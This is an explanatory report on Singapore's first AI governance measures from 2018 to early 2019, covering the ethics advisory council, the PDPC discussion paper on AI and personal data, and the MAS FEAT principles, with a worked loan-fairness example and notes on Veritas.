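# Singapore's First AI Governance Steps: The Ethics Advisory Council, the Personal Data Discussion Paper and the FEAT Principles, 2018 to January 2019

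## What did Singapore set up in 2018, and who was on the advisory council?

Between April 2018 and January 2019, Singapore issued its first guidance to companies on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI). The guidance dealt mainly with software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as whether a bank should lend to an applicant. In that period, the government appointed an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, the data protection regulator published a discussion paper, and the central bank issued principles for the financial sector. The data protection regulator then turned its paper into a Model AI Governance Framework for companies in any industry. The guidance was not binding and created no new legal obligations, but existing law, in particular the law on personal data, still applied to companies' AI systems.

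### The agencies and the law

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) promotes and regulates Singapore's digital and media industries. In a fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), IMDA described its regulatory job as safeguarding consumers "while fostering a pro-business environment".

The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) enforces the Personal Data Protection Act 2012, which governs how organisations collect, use and disclose information about individuals. Parliament passed the act on 15 October 2012 after a year of consultations. The Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) announced in *Commission and Advisory Committee to Administer and Advise on Personal Data Protection* (2012) that the commission would start work on 2 January 2013.

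Under section 5 of the act, however, IMDA is itself the PDPC, as the commission noted in a footnote to its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019). So the agency that encouraged companies to adopt AI also policed how they used personal data. Some officials held posts under both names. Yeong Zee Kin, for example, was deputy commissioner of the PDPC and assistant chief executive of IMDA. He explained the AI initiatives to lawyers in a slide deck, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore*.

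The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, acted first, as the law firm BLG reported in *Regulators Turn Eye to AI, Data Analytics and Robo-Advice* (2018).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2018 | MAS announces that it is writing a guide for the financial industry with a committee on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) |
| 5 June 2018 | The minister for communications and information announces the Advisory Council, the PDPC's discussion paper and a research programme |
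| 30 August 2018 | The minister names the council's members |
| 24 September 2018 | Singapore Management University opens the centre that runs the research programme |
| 12 November 2018 | MAS issues the FEAT principles |
| 30 November 2018 | The Advisory Council meets for the first time |
| 23 January 2019 | Singapore releases the Model Framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos |

### The June initiatives

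S. Iswaran, the minister, announced the June package at Innovfest Unbound, a technology conference. His *Speech by Mr S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information* (2018) and IMDA's fact sheet of the same day presented the council, the discussion paper and the research programme as parts of one plan. The PDPC's paper, on AI and personal data, provided a first draft for debate and a common set of definitions. The council would use it to frame its discussions. Researchers at Singapore Management University (SMU) would study the legal and policy questions that needed more time and support the council with their findings.

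Seven weeks later, in *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*, Tan (2018) told a privacy conference that the PDPC would work with the council to convert the paper into a model framework "in the coming months". According to Yeong's slides, the council was also meant to guide the research programme. MAS, which had helped the PDPC prepare the paper, planned to use it in the FEAT committee's discussions.

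The research programme was the only one of the three with a published budget. In January 2018 the National Research Foundation, a government funding body, and IMDA invited all of Singapore's institutes of higher learning to apply. The SMU School of Law won S$4.5 million over five years, its largest research grant since its founding in 2007, according to SMU (2018). The grant funded a Centre for AI and Data Governance under the law school's dean, Goh Yihan. At the opening in September the university listed eight projects, including work on trust in AI, privacy, changes to the labour force, automated vehicles, financial technology and intellectual property, according to SMU (2018). The PDPC later set aside legal liability, intellectual property and effects on employment and competition in the Model Framework, and named the centre as a place to study them.

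Tan called the centre independent, though Yeong's slides show that the executive committee above it included the National Research Foundation, IMDA and the national AI programme as well as the university. The centre also had a separate panel of sixteen outside experts, including two from Microsoft and one from the bank DBS. Both companies also had seats on the Advisory Council.

A fourth body, the Regulators Roundtable on AI Governance, got much less publicity. Yeong's slides describe it as a group of sector regulators and other public agencies. It had to agree on common principles across sectors, so that a hospital and an insurer would not face contradictory advice, and to coordinate sectoral regulation "where necessary". The roundtable would add regulators' views to the industry and consumer views gathered by the council. The council had no power to make binding rules on AI, so any that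 emerged from this arrangement would probably come from the agencies at the roundtable.

### The Advisory Council

IMDA gave the council three tasks in June. The council would talk to companies' ethics boards about the problems AI raised for them, and to consumer advocates about what people expected and would accept. It would persuade investors to consider ethics when funding businesses that develop or adopt AI. It would also help set up a panel of legal and technical experts and a panel of international experts. In addition to these tasks, the council would help the government write ethics standards, reference frameworks and codes of practice "for the voluntary adoption by the industry".

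The council could only advise. It could not investigate companies, hear complaints or impose penalties, and IMDA's descriptions of its work refer to AI in the private sector, not to the government's own systems. According to Yeong's slides, its brief went beyond voluntary codes to include recommendations on issues that might call for regulation or legislation.

V.K. Rajah, the chairman, had been managing partner of a large law firm, a judge of appeal and attorney-general, and had worked as an international arbitrator since 2017, according to a speaker profile, Asia Tech x Singapore's *V K Rajah SC* (2021). The minister named the other ten members on 30 August. IMDA listed all eleven in *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018):

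| Member | Post at the time |
|---|---|
| V.K. Rajah (chairman) | Essex Court Chambers Duxton |
| Jenni Aldrich | Asia Pacific vice president of legal, Google |
| Amit Anand | Co-founder and managing partner, Jungle Ventures |
| Chan Heng Chee | Chairman of the Singapore University of Technology and Design's Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities |
| Chen Wei | Chief operating officer, Social Credits |
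| Chia Song Hwee | President and chief operating officer, Temasek International |
| Andreas Ebert | Worldwide national technology officer, Microsoft |
| Piyush Gupta | Chief executive officer, DBS Group |
| Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa | Founder, Parrot Social |
| Peter Ho | Chairman, National Supercomputing Centre Steering Committee |
| Sara Yu Siying | Vice president and deputy general counsel, Alibaba Group |

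Eight of the eleven members held posts at companies. IMDA wrote that the council also included "advocates of social and consumer interests", but did not say who they were. No consumer association appears among the members' affiliations.

The council first met on 30 November 2018, almost six months after the minister announced it. MAS had already issued the FEAT principles, so the council as a body can have had little to do with them. Remolina and Seah (2019), in *How to address the AI Governance discussion?*, describe a six-month consultation on the Model Framework that began in June 2018, so most of the consultation was over before the council met.

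According to IMDA's *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council*, members discussed the PDPC's paper, made "many suggestions" for improving the draft framework and called for wider consultation on it. IMDA did not report which changes the members asked for or which ones the PDPC accepted. The wider consultation began eight weeks after the meeting, when the government released the Model Framework for public comment and trial use, as IMDA announced in *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019).

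After that the council appears mostly in other bodies' documents. The PDPC acknowledged its advice on both the first edition of the framework and the second, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). MCI (2020) told parliament that the council had gathered industry views and advised on writing and updating the framework. The expert panels are less well documented. IMDA's August 2018 release mentions only that the council could draw on experts from different fields, and the agency's later fact sheet, *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020), doesn't mention the panels.

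The council's most distinct later work concerned jobs. In 2019 it invited the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities to suggest ways of bringing AI into workplaces where people were anxious about it. This led to PDPC's *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI* (2020), which recommends that employers break each job into tasks, decide task by task what AI should do, and consult staff on which tasks they value. Rajah wrote the foreword, and Chan, who chaired the centre and sat on the council, wrote the preface. The guide, like the rest, is voluntary, and it disclaims any "moral obligation against retrenchment" ("retrenchment" is the Singaporean term for layoffs).

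Rajah was still chairman in July 2021. The latest mention of the council found is from 2023, when MCI named it in replies to parliament as one of its channels for keeping in touch with industry. No minutes or separate reports by the council have been found, nor any announcement that it has closed.

### Why the government did it, and whom it asked

Officials gave two reasons, consumer trust and Singapore's ambition to become a hub for AI, and treated the first as a condition of the second. If people distrusted AI, they would not use it, and companies would have less reason to build it in Singapore. Iswaran argued that good rules enable innovation "by building public trust". Tan argued for a middle ground. Strict data protection law might earn a country a reputation for empowering consumers but drive business away, while silence from the regulator would hurt public confidence and slow adoption.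 Since companies had only begun to explore AI, Tan wanted to leave them room. That reasoning leads fairly directly to voluntary guidance.

Growth was the larger of the two aims, at least by budget. In 2017 the government had set up AI Singapore, a national programme to build up research and help companies use AI, with up to S$150 million in funding, about 33 times the SMU grant. In the speech that launched the council, Iswaran also described a review of the data protection act. It might let companies use people's data in a new way if they notified them and gave them a period to opt out, with accountability measures to protect them.

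The main argument for filling most of the council's seats from companies that the guidance was meant for is that policymakers need their knowledge. Roland Bouffanais and Lim Sun Sun, two professors at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, made this argument in the *Business Times* before the members were known. They wrote in *Keep an eye on AI and Big Data* (2018) that deep learning is too complicated for policymakers to judge alone, and that a "well-constituted" council of experts from academia and industry could assess it for them. Remolina and Seah add that regulators learn what a technology can and cannot do when companies try out draft guidance and report back, and that AI was "too new and too nascent to have firm rules". They were defending the approach as insiders, since they worked at the SMU centre, on public research money, and wrote the text as a speech for its director.

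Bouffanais and Lim also worried that powerful corporations hold much of the world's data "beyond the control of any state", an awkward concern for a council that included Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. The council the minister named differed slightly from the one they had described. Chan was the only member listed with a university post, and none of the eleven posts was in AI research.

There is no evidence that any member bent the guidance in their employer's favour. The members also did not choose the voluntary approach, because the government had settled on it in June, before it named anyone but the chairman. If they had much influence, it would have been on the details of the framework and through any advice on whether legislation should follow, but outsiders cannot see what they contributed to either. In March 2020 MCI told parliament that it had no immediate plans for AI laws because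 the technology was still nascent, and cited the council as one of the measures it had taken instead. It is not known whether the council had recommended this approach.

Consumer representation was the weaker part of the council's design. Having both Google's lawyer and a consumer advocate can be better than having either one alone, because the advocate can ask how a proposal could hurt customers and the lawyer can explain what the company is able to do. But the advocate needs to be on the council and have an organisation behind them. IMDA had promised "representatives for consumer interest" in June but never identified them. The nineteen organisations that the PDPC thanked for feedback on the Model Framework included DBS, Microsoft and Temasek, which all had people on the council, as well as Facebook, IBM and several trade associations, but no consumer group. The complaint came up again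 in February 2024, when See Jinli Jean, a nominated member of parliament, asked whether the ministry would extend its consultation on a newer AI framework beyond technology firms to workers and consumer groups (MCI 2024).

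## What did the June 2018 discussion paper propose?

The PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) is a sixteen-page proposal for how companies could use AI responsibly. It contains two principles, a four-stage framework for applying them, and a method for deciding how much say a person should have when AI makes or supports a decision. The commission called the paper a "preliminary analysis" and limited it to commercial uses of AI. As a data protection regulator, it said it took up the subject because AI in a service-based economy would probably end up in systems that process personal data.

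### The case for light-touch guidance

The PDPC argued that governance of AI should be "light-touch" and technology-neutral, meaning that the same guidance should apply to any kind of AI. It worried that detailed rules introduced too early could hinder the technology or push it in the wrong direction. If a regulator in 2018 had required lenders to use only models that a clerk could follow step by step, lenders would have avoided neural networks, even where another safeguard could have protected borrowers just as well.

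Yeong made the same case in an interview with ITU News, *How Singapore aims to ensure consumer trust in Artificial Intelligence*. He thought legislation would be premature and "could stifle innovation", but he wanted to discuss the problems before they occurred. He did not rule out regulating later, and said sector regulators could adapt the voluntary framework to their own industries.

Singapore's regulators had already used this approach for cloud computing, as Nestarcova (2018) describes in *Report on Tech.Law Fest 2018 in Singapore*. MAS consulted Microsoft and other providers and updated its outsourcing guidelines in 2016, and the banks' association then wrote a non-binding guide to using the cloud. The PDPC hoped for something similar with AI and encouraged trade associations, professional bodies and interest groups to turn its paper into voluntary codes for their sectors. But banks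 already had a regulator that supervised them closely and had told them what it expected. Online shops have no comparable supervisor, so a voluntary code for retailers would have less regulatory backing.

The argument about premature rules is also stronger against some rules than others. For example, a duty to tell rejected applicants that software had assessed them would not push developers towards any particular type of AI. Four years earlier, two American law professors, Citron and Pasquale (2014), had argued for binding safeguards in *The Scored Society*. They wrote that companies could not be relied on to regulate their own scoring of people, because a company's job is to find the most efficient method, not to protect values such as fairness. They wanted licensing and audits for scoring systems in areas such as employment, insurance and health care. The PDPC cited the article as the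 source for its three models of human involvement but did not take up those proposals.

### Who the guidance was for

The PDPC divided the people and companies involved in AI into three groups. AI developers build AI applications, devices with AI features, or components for other companies' products. User companies sell products that contain AI or use it in their operations, as a bank does to process loan applications. The third group is consumers, who also supply data for AI models, according to the PDPC's short primer, *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2018).

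The division matters because the company that deals with the customer often did not build the system and may not be able to explain it. The commission therefore suggested that developers design systems they can explain to user companies. A user company that buys a finished product still needs to understand its risks, such as bias hidden in the developer's training data.

The commission did not try to settle who should be legally liable when an AI system causes harm, though it expected the records it recommended to be useful as evidence in disputes. It kept to this position for years. When it consulted on new guidelines in 2023, a respondent asked for a general rule that organisations are fully responsible for what their AI systems decide. The commission refused in its *Response to Feedback on Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines* (2024), because liability beyond data protection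 fell outside the act.

### The two principles

The first principle is that decisions made by AI, or with its help, should be explainable, transparent and fair. The PDPC filled in the three terms partly with questions for discussion:

- **Explainable:** Can the company explain a decision, and the data behind it, in non-technical terms?
- **Transparent:** Can it tell customers how and when it uses AI in decisions that affect them? Each party should also be accountable for its own part, such as the algorithm, the application or the final decision.
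- **Fair:** Do the training data, the software and the choice of model avoid unintentional discrimination? One suggested practice was to monitor decisions for it.

The commission did not define fairness, so a lender trying to follow the principle would not have learned whether to aim for equal approval rates across groups, equal error rates or something else.

The second principle is that AI systems should be human-centric, meaning that companies should design them around the individual customer. Decisions should benefit or assist people and should not cause foreseeable harm. The commission defined harm to include physical, psychological, emotional and economic harm, so a wrongly refused loan counts as well as an injury from a robot. Its examples of human-centric AI include a robotic arm that stops when someone steps into its working area, and automatic approval of travel insurance, which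 can make decisions more consistent.

There is an exception where harm is necessary "when weighed against the greater good", but the company should still minimise it. The commission adapted this part from UNICEF's humanitarian principles, but a company, unlike a relief agency, may profit from the decision it is weighing. The paper contains no guidance on who should do the weighing.

### From objectives to customer service

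The framework had four stages, and companies could adopt all or part of it. In the first, a company would set its objectives. The PDPC proposed three: being able to explain or verify how the AI works, handling data accountably, and communicating openly with the other parties.

"Or verify" is the fallback for systems that nobody can explain well, such as some neural networks. The company should at least be able to verify that such a system performs as expected and stays within set technical and ethical limits, for example by testing it before release and monitoring it in use. The commission noted that human oversight is usually a core part of verification. Companies should plan for verification from the start, so that the system records the data needed for monitoring.

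Such verification is a sensible minimum, but it does not explain individual decisions. A bank might verify that its model predicts defaults accurately and that approval rates for men and women stay within a chosen range. A rejected applicant would still not know why the bank rejected her, or whether it had used a wrong figure for her income. The bank would also be checking its model against limits it had set itself. The commission asked whether verification could be "equally effective" but did not answer.

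The second stage consists of seven organisational measures, from which companies could choose:

| Measure | What the PDPC suggested |
|---|---|
| Internal governance | Make sure departments know their responsibilities, review exceptions and fully automated decisions, and report problems to the right level of management |
| Risk assessment | Identify expected and worst-case effects when choosing a model, include ethical questions, and document the results |
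| Reviews | Check from time to time, and after significant changes, whether it is still appropriate to rely on AI |
| Data provenance | Record where data came from, and consider scoring how accurate it is |
| Repeatability | Test whether the system makes the same decision in the same situation, and plan how to handle exceptions |
| Traceability | Keep an audit trail of decisions and a "black box recorder" of the input data |
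| Model tuning | Document why the company chose a model, and update it as data and conditions change |

A repeatable system can still be wrong, for example by rejecting the same qualified applicant every time. Traceability is more useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision, because the records can show what data the system used. Under the same heading, the commission discussed audits of the algorithm but did not take a position on whether every company should have them. It noted that auditors need enough expertise to understand the algorithm, and that developers may want to keep its details confidential.

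The third stage covers customers. The commission asked companies to consider telling people that they use AI in decisions, whether it makes the decision or only assists. They should also consider explaining how they use it, either in general terms beforehand or in response to a request about a particular decision. The commission also suggested that companies test whether the interface is easy to use, consider telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, and provide a channel, such as an email address, for customers to give feedback and correct their data. Section 22 of the data protection act already required an organisation that does not make a requested correction to note the request in its records, as Yeong explained in his slides.

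The commission was more cautious about letting customers opt out of fully automated decisions. It acknowledged that an opt-out could reduce efficiency, be technically impossible or make a service uncompetitive, but still asked companies to consider one, particularly where a decision could affect someone significantly. It also asked them to consider letting people request a review of a decision, which it thought "could be reasonable" when the decision was fully automated. It did not specify who should carry out the review or how quickly.

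### How much say should a person have?

In the fourth stage, the company decides how far to involve a person in decisions. The PDPC described three models:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** The system suggests one or more options and a person makes the final decision. In the commission's example, an employee receives options that fit the case in hand.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** A person has already made a choice and the system suggests ways to carry it out. A driver enters a destination, for example, and a navigation system suggests routes.
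- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** The system decides automatically, based on a set of scenarios fixed in advance. A cleaning robot works out the best path through a building and avoids areas that people have marked as off limits.

The terms come from the debate about autonomous weapons. In the version that Citron and Pasquale quote, an "in-the-loop" weapon fires only on a human command, an "on-the-loop" weapon fires by itself but a human operator can override it, and an "out-of-the-loop" weapon acts without any human input. The driver in the PDPC's middle category chooses from a list, much like the employee in the first example, rather than supervising a machine that acts alone. This makes the first two models hard to tell apart, and a system that makes decisions while an employee watches and can step in does not clearly fit any of the models. The commission rewrote the definition in January 2019.

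The examples also have less serious consequences than the decisions the guidance mainly covered, since navigation systems and cleaning robots aren't used to judge people. A model that learns from past loans and then approves new ones automatically does not fit the third definition well either, because nobody has written out its scenarios in advance.

To choose between the models, a company can use a matrix that rates how likely a decision is to harm the customer and how severe the harm would be:

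| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | Serious but unlikely | Serious and likely: the PDPC suggests human-in-the-loop |
| **Low severity** | Minor and unlikely | Minor but likely |

The matrix makes a company think about the customer before automating a decision, and a small firm can use it without hiring a specialist. But the company does the rating itself, without any thresholds for "high" and "low". The rating also covers only one customer at a time, so a small loss for each of a million customers could be placed in the bottom row.

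### Can the company then tell customers less?

The PDPC worked through the top right-hand cell, where harm is both likely and severe. In this case, the company may choose to have a person make the final decision. Because of the risk, it should also concentrate on repeatability and traceability. Since the decision is not automated, the company may decide that it need not give customers "too much information about its internal processes".

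This has some merit, since an employee who makes a decision can give reasons for it and answer questions, and most customers would learn little from a technical description of the software. The wording is also fairly narrow, so a bank could withhold the details of its model and still tell applicants that it uses one, as the commission had suggested in the third stage.

But the step depends on the employee really making the decision. Suppose a bank's software recommends rejecting 100 loan applications and the loan officer overrules it twice. If the officer studied each file and agreed with the software 98 times, a person made those decisions. If the officer had two minutes per file and saw little except a score, the software in effect rejected 98 people, and they need an explanation as much as if there had been no officer. In the first stage, the commission had warned against decision-making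 that is "overly reliant on AI to suggest decisions".

Even a careful officer can miss things that the customer would notice. If the software has attached someone else's debt to an applicant's file, the officer may see only a poor credit record. The applicant could correct the mistake, but only if the bank says that the debt was the reason for its decision. Citron and Pasquale wanted both human review and records that people could use to challenge their scores. In the PDPC's illustration, human review partly replaces those records for the customers who face the greatest risk of harm. Withholding the reason from customers would not save the company much work, because it would already be keeping the records for traceability.

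A human's final say is a poor reason to disclose less, unless the company can show that its staff exercise independent judgment. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), legal scholars and courts have since focused on whether the people who supervise such systems are equipped and willing to use their final say. The three factors that the PDPC's paper told companies to consider for reviews of decisions would be a better test for disclosure. They are the degree of automation, how far the company uses AI in the decision and the effect on the individual. In its January 2019 framework, the PDPC asked companies for general information on whether their products and services use AI, and its examples included a navigation system whose user makes the final choice.

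### Who commented, and how lawyers read it

The PDPC thanked 22 organisations and individuals for feedback on the paper. Thirteen were public bodies, including MAS, the Ministry of Health, the Attorney-General's Chambers and IMDA. Eight were companies and associations: Adobe, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Facebook, Microsoft, Symantec, the software industry group BSA, and the data protection officers' association AsiaDPO. The other was Steven Tucker, a doctor who had founded a medical practice and was chief medical officer of CXA Group.

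Of the paper's three groups, AI developers were well represented. The list includes no banks, insurers or retailers, although the guidance was largely for companies like these. It also includes no consumer associations, though the public bodies on it included the Competition and Consumer Commission. After publication, PDPC used its web page for the paper, *Discussion Paper Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data*, to invite feedback from others by email and offer them a chance to join the Advisory Council's discussions.

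Law firms treated the paper as an early sign of what regulators might want. In June, CMS Holborn Asia's *Singapore to form Advisory Council for ethical use of AI* predicted some form of regulation or guidance, "whether binding or not", and expected companies to watch that it did not hold back innovation. Baker & McKenzie.Wong & Leow, in a note published by Conventus Law (2018), described "obligations" that would fall mainly on developers and user companies, but said none was binding yet. The firm suggested that in-house lawyers and compliance officers could use the paper to argue for more resources for data practices, and thought the industry's response would determine whether the regulator kept its light-touch approach. In November, Jones Day's *PDPC Issues Discussion Paper On Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data* (2018) only summarised the proposal for clients.

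## What did the FEAT principles ask of banks and insurers?

On 12 November 2018, MAS issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for firms that offer financial products and services. They cover "artificial intelligence and data analytics" (AIDA), so they apply to an ordinary statistical credit score as well as a neural network. The principles were voluntary, like the PDPC's discussion paper, but MAS asked for more than the PDPC in some places. For example, the PDPC had asked companies to consider letting customers request a review of a decision, while MAS said that customers should have a way to appeal.

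### Who wrote them

MAS developed the principles with a ten-member committee. Its co-chairs were David Hardoon, MAS's chief data officer, and Hsieh Fu Hua, a former chairman of the banking group UOB. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Financial Industry To Develop Guidance* (2018), a copy of MAS's April press release, lists the other eight members. Six were data, analytics or technology executives at the banks DBS, OCBC, UOB and Standard Chartered, the insurer Allianz and the Singapore Exchange. Teo Swee Lian, a company director, and V.K. Rajah, who would soon chair the Advisory Council, were advisers.

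Most of these people worked for firms that the principles would cover, and many were in charge of data there. They would have known which requests a bank could meet. The committee had no consumer representative. MAS planned to seek the industry's views in the second quarter of 2018. Its November release, *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (Mondo Visione, 2018), credits feedback from financial institutions, industry associations, fintech firms, technology providers and academics, but does not mention customers.

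The FEAT principles overlapped with the PDPC's discussion paper, which MAS had helped to prepare. Both deal with explanations, reviews and unintended discrimination. The committee did not adopt the PDPC's matrix of probability and severity or its three models of human involvement. None of the 14 principles repeats the PDPC's suggestion that a company could tell customers less when an employee makes the final decision.

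Ravi Menon, MAS's managing director, presented the principles as the world's first guidelines set jointly by a regulator and an industry. "I'm told this is the first of its kind in the world," he said, according to Connected to India's *Singapore introduces world's first FEAT principles to promote responsible use of AI*. *Meet FEAT* (2018), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, described them as "believed to be the first" guidelines of their kind from a central bank or financial regulator. An MAS official's timeline in Li (2021), *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, shows the Hong Kong Monetary Authority issuing its AI principles a year later, in November 2019. That is consistent with the claim, but the timeline doesn't cover every regulator.

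### The 14 principles

The table paraphrases the principles. *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from the international financial inclusion initiative FIGI, reprints their text in an annex. A "data subject" is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant.

| Group | No. | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1 | Not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, unless it can justify the decisions |
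| | 2 | Be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs |
| | 3 | Regularly check data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias |
| | 4 | Regularly review decisions to see that models behave as intended |
| Ethics | 5 | Use AIDA in line with its own ethical standards, values and codes of conduct |
| | 6 | Hold AIDA-driven decisions to at least the ethical standards that apply to human ones |
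| Internal accountability | 7 | Have an appropriate internal authority approve the use of AIDA in decisions |
| | 8 | Answer for models it buys as well as those it builds |
| | 9 | Make management and the board aware of how it uses AIDA |
| External accountability | 10 | Give data subjects channels to ask about decisions, appeal and request a review |
| | 11 | Take verified and relevant extra data from the data subject into account in a review |
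| Transparency | 12 | Tell data subjects, unprompted and in its general communication, that it uses AIDA |
| | 13 | Explain on request which data it used about the person and how the data affected the decision |
| | 14 | Explain on request what consequences the decision may have for the person |

The most important word in the fairness group is "justified". Lenders have to treat applicants differently because some are less likely to repay, and insurers charge more for some risks than for others, so a ban on all disadvantage would put both out of business. But MAS did not define what counts as a justification. Within weeks, the consulting firm PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) noted this and concluded that each firm would have to settle the matter in its internal rules. The principle's wording does not prevent a bank from arguing that lending less to some group is justified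 because it is more profitable.

Principles 1 and 2 also cover different problems. A bank can remove sex from its model and still approve fewer women, for instance because the model marks down applicants with career breaks. The bank would still have to justify that result under principle 1, even though it would no longer have to justify using sex under principle 2.

The ethics principles depend heavily on the firm's own standards. Principle 5 requires little of a bank with a vague code of conduct. Principle 6 adds a minimum, so a bank cannot excuse a decision by saying that software made it. PwC called this a pragmatic solution because there was no globally recognised ethics framework for AI. How much principle 6 demands depends on whether a model is compared with the standard a bank sets for its loan officers or with what the officers actually do. If they have been turning down good applicants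 from one neighbourhood for years, a model trained on their decisions could do the same and be no worse than they were.

Principle 8 matters because many firms buy their models. Like the PDPC, MAS did not settle how a bank and its supplier should divide the cost of a mistake, but the bank can't send a rejected applicant to the supplier for an answer. Before signing the contract, it therefore needs to negotiate enough access to test the model and explain its results. PwC advised firms to apply principle 8 together with MAS's existing guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk. It also connected principles 7 to 9 with guidelines on the individual accountability of managers, which MAS had put out for consultation in April 2018. Although the principles were voluntary, firms had reasons to take them seriously because they dealt with matters that MAS already supervised.

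Principles 10 and 11 are probably the most useful of the 14 for customers. For example, an applicant whose file contains someone else's debt can appeal and send proof, which the bank should take into account. PwC found that MAS gave very little guidance on which channels to offer, when an appeal is justified, how thorough a review should be or which extra data count as "verified and relevant".

A rejected applicant can appeal only if she knows there is something to appeal against. Under principle 12, the bank has to tell customers unprompted only that it uses AIDA, and a sentence on its website might be enough. It explains her own case only if she asks. Explaining every decision unprompted would cost more, and many successful applicants would not read the explanation. Rejected applicants have more reason to read one, and MAS could have asked firms to send the main reasons with each rejection.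 Even explanations on request were a substantial demand in 2018. PwC expected them to require "significant changes" to the screens and forms that customers use, and possibly to the models themselves, though it was also selling help with such changes. It compared them to rights under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Those rights are law, whereas a Singaporean bank that refused to explain a decision would only have departed from a voluntary principle.

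### Materiality

MAS expected firms to match their controls to the "materiality" of the decision, meaning how much is at stake. A model that picks which customers receive an email about a new credit card might need only a basic check once a year. A model that rejects mortgage applications would need testing before release, senior approval, close monitoring and a working appeals process.

This keeps the principles affordable for a small fintech firm to follow and stops a bank from spending its specialists' time on trivial systems. But each firm rates its own models, as it would under the PDPC's matrix, and has a reason to rate them as minor because that means less work. The card email may also matter more than it seems if the card has a low interest rate and the model never offers it to older customers.

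The principles were also "not intended to be prescriptive", in PwC's words. Firms were to consider them when writing or revising their internal rules. According to *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, one of MAS's aims was to help firms put governance into practice in their own setting. PwC nevertheless told clients to treat the text as a "rough blueprint" for regulation that might be a few years away.

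### A loan model with a 15-point gap

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans and approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. All the figures in this example are invented.

The bank should notice the gap when it reviews its data and decisions under principles 3 and 4, if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. It then has to find the cause. If the model relies on income and existing debt, the bank can argue that both help predict repayment. If the model relies on nationality, the bank also has to justify using it under principle 2.

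Under the ethics principles, the bank would compare the model with its code of conduct and the standards for its loan officers. Under principles 7 to 9, an authorised person would approve the model, the board would know that the bank uses it, and the bank would be accountable for the gap even if a supplier had built the model. A rejected applicant from group B could appeal, correct her data and ask how her income affected the result. She would not learn about the 15-point gap or whether the model puts her group at a disadvantage, because no principle requires the bank to publish approval rates by group.

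None of the 14 principles sets a numerical limit on the gap. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Here the ratio is three-quarters, so the bank would fail that test.

MAS also did not choose a measure of fairness, and a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 700 in group A and 500 in group B would repay. The model approves 600 people in group A, including 560 who would repay, and 450 in group B, including 400 who would repay.

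| Measure | Group A | Group B | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 45% | The model favours group A |
| Share of those who would repay that the model approves | 80% | 80% | The model treats the groups equally |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 93% | 89% | The model is, if anything, more lenient with group B |

The bank cannot satisfy everyone. To bring group B up to 60%, it would have to approve another 150 people. Only 100 of those it rejected would repay, so at least 50 of the new loans would go bad, which would hurt the borrowers as well as the bank. But group B may have lower incomes because of past discrimination, and a bank that relies on the second measure would carry those effects into its lending. The second measure is also hard to check, because a bank doesn't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

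This is a good reason for MAS not to have imposed a single measure on all products, but a weaker one for letting firms choose both the measure and the limit without asking them to publish either. The bank in the example has an obvious incentive to choose the second row.

### Veritas: methods for measuring fairness

MAS addressed part of this problem with Veritas, a project in which a consortium of financial and technology firms developed ways to test AI systems against the FEAT principles. The deputy prime minister announced it at the Singapore FinTech Festival in 2019 as part of the national AI strategy. According to Li, the first phase covered only fairness and two uses in banking, credit scoring and customer marketing. MAS announced the end of that phase in January 2021 (Corneille, 2021, *MAS announces successful conclusion of the first phase of Veritas initiative*). The consortium published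 white papers and open-source Python code. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation that worked on the project, describes its part in developing the method, metrics and tools in a case study titled *Monetary Authority of Singapore*.

The method has five parts. The firm describes the system's purpose and context, examines the data and model for unintended bias, measures the disadvantage, justifies its use of personal attributes, and examines how it monitors the system. Li's slides distinguish between the people who develop a system, those who deploy it and those who assess it. The firm chooses its fairness measures before the analysis and explains why it chose them. The method produces a self-assessment report, and others inside the firm comment on it before any external reporting.

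For the loan model, the bank would have to state which row of the table it relies on and why. This improves on the principles alone because a risk manager, or a supervisor who asks for the document, can challenge the bank's written reasons. But the bank still makes the choice and sets the limit, and it could reasonably defend any of the three rows.

The second phase extended the work to the other principles and to insurance, with underwriting and fraud detection among the test cases. In February 2022 the consortium, by then 27 firms and organisations, released five white papers, a checklist for use during software development and an improved fairness method, according to the MAS release carried by Mondo Visione. It also released a toolkit that automates the calculation of fairness measures, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies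 for responsible use of AI* (2022). The toolkit makes it easy to calculate all three rows, so a bank has less excuse for looking at only one.

### From principles to supervision

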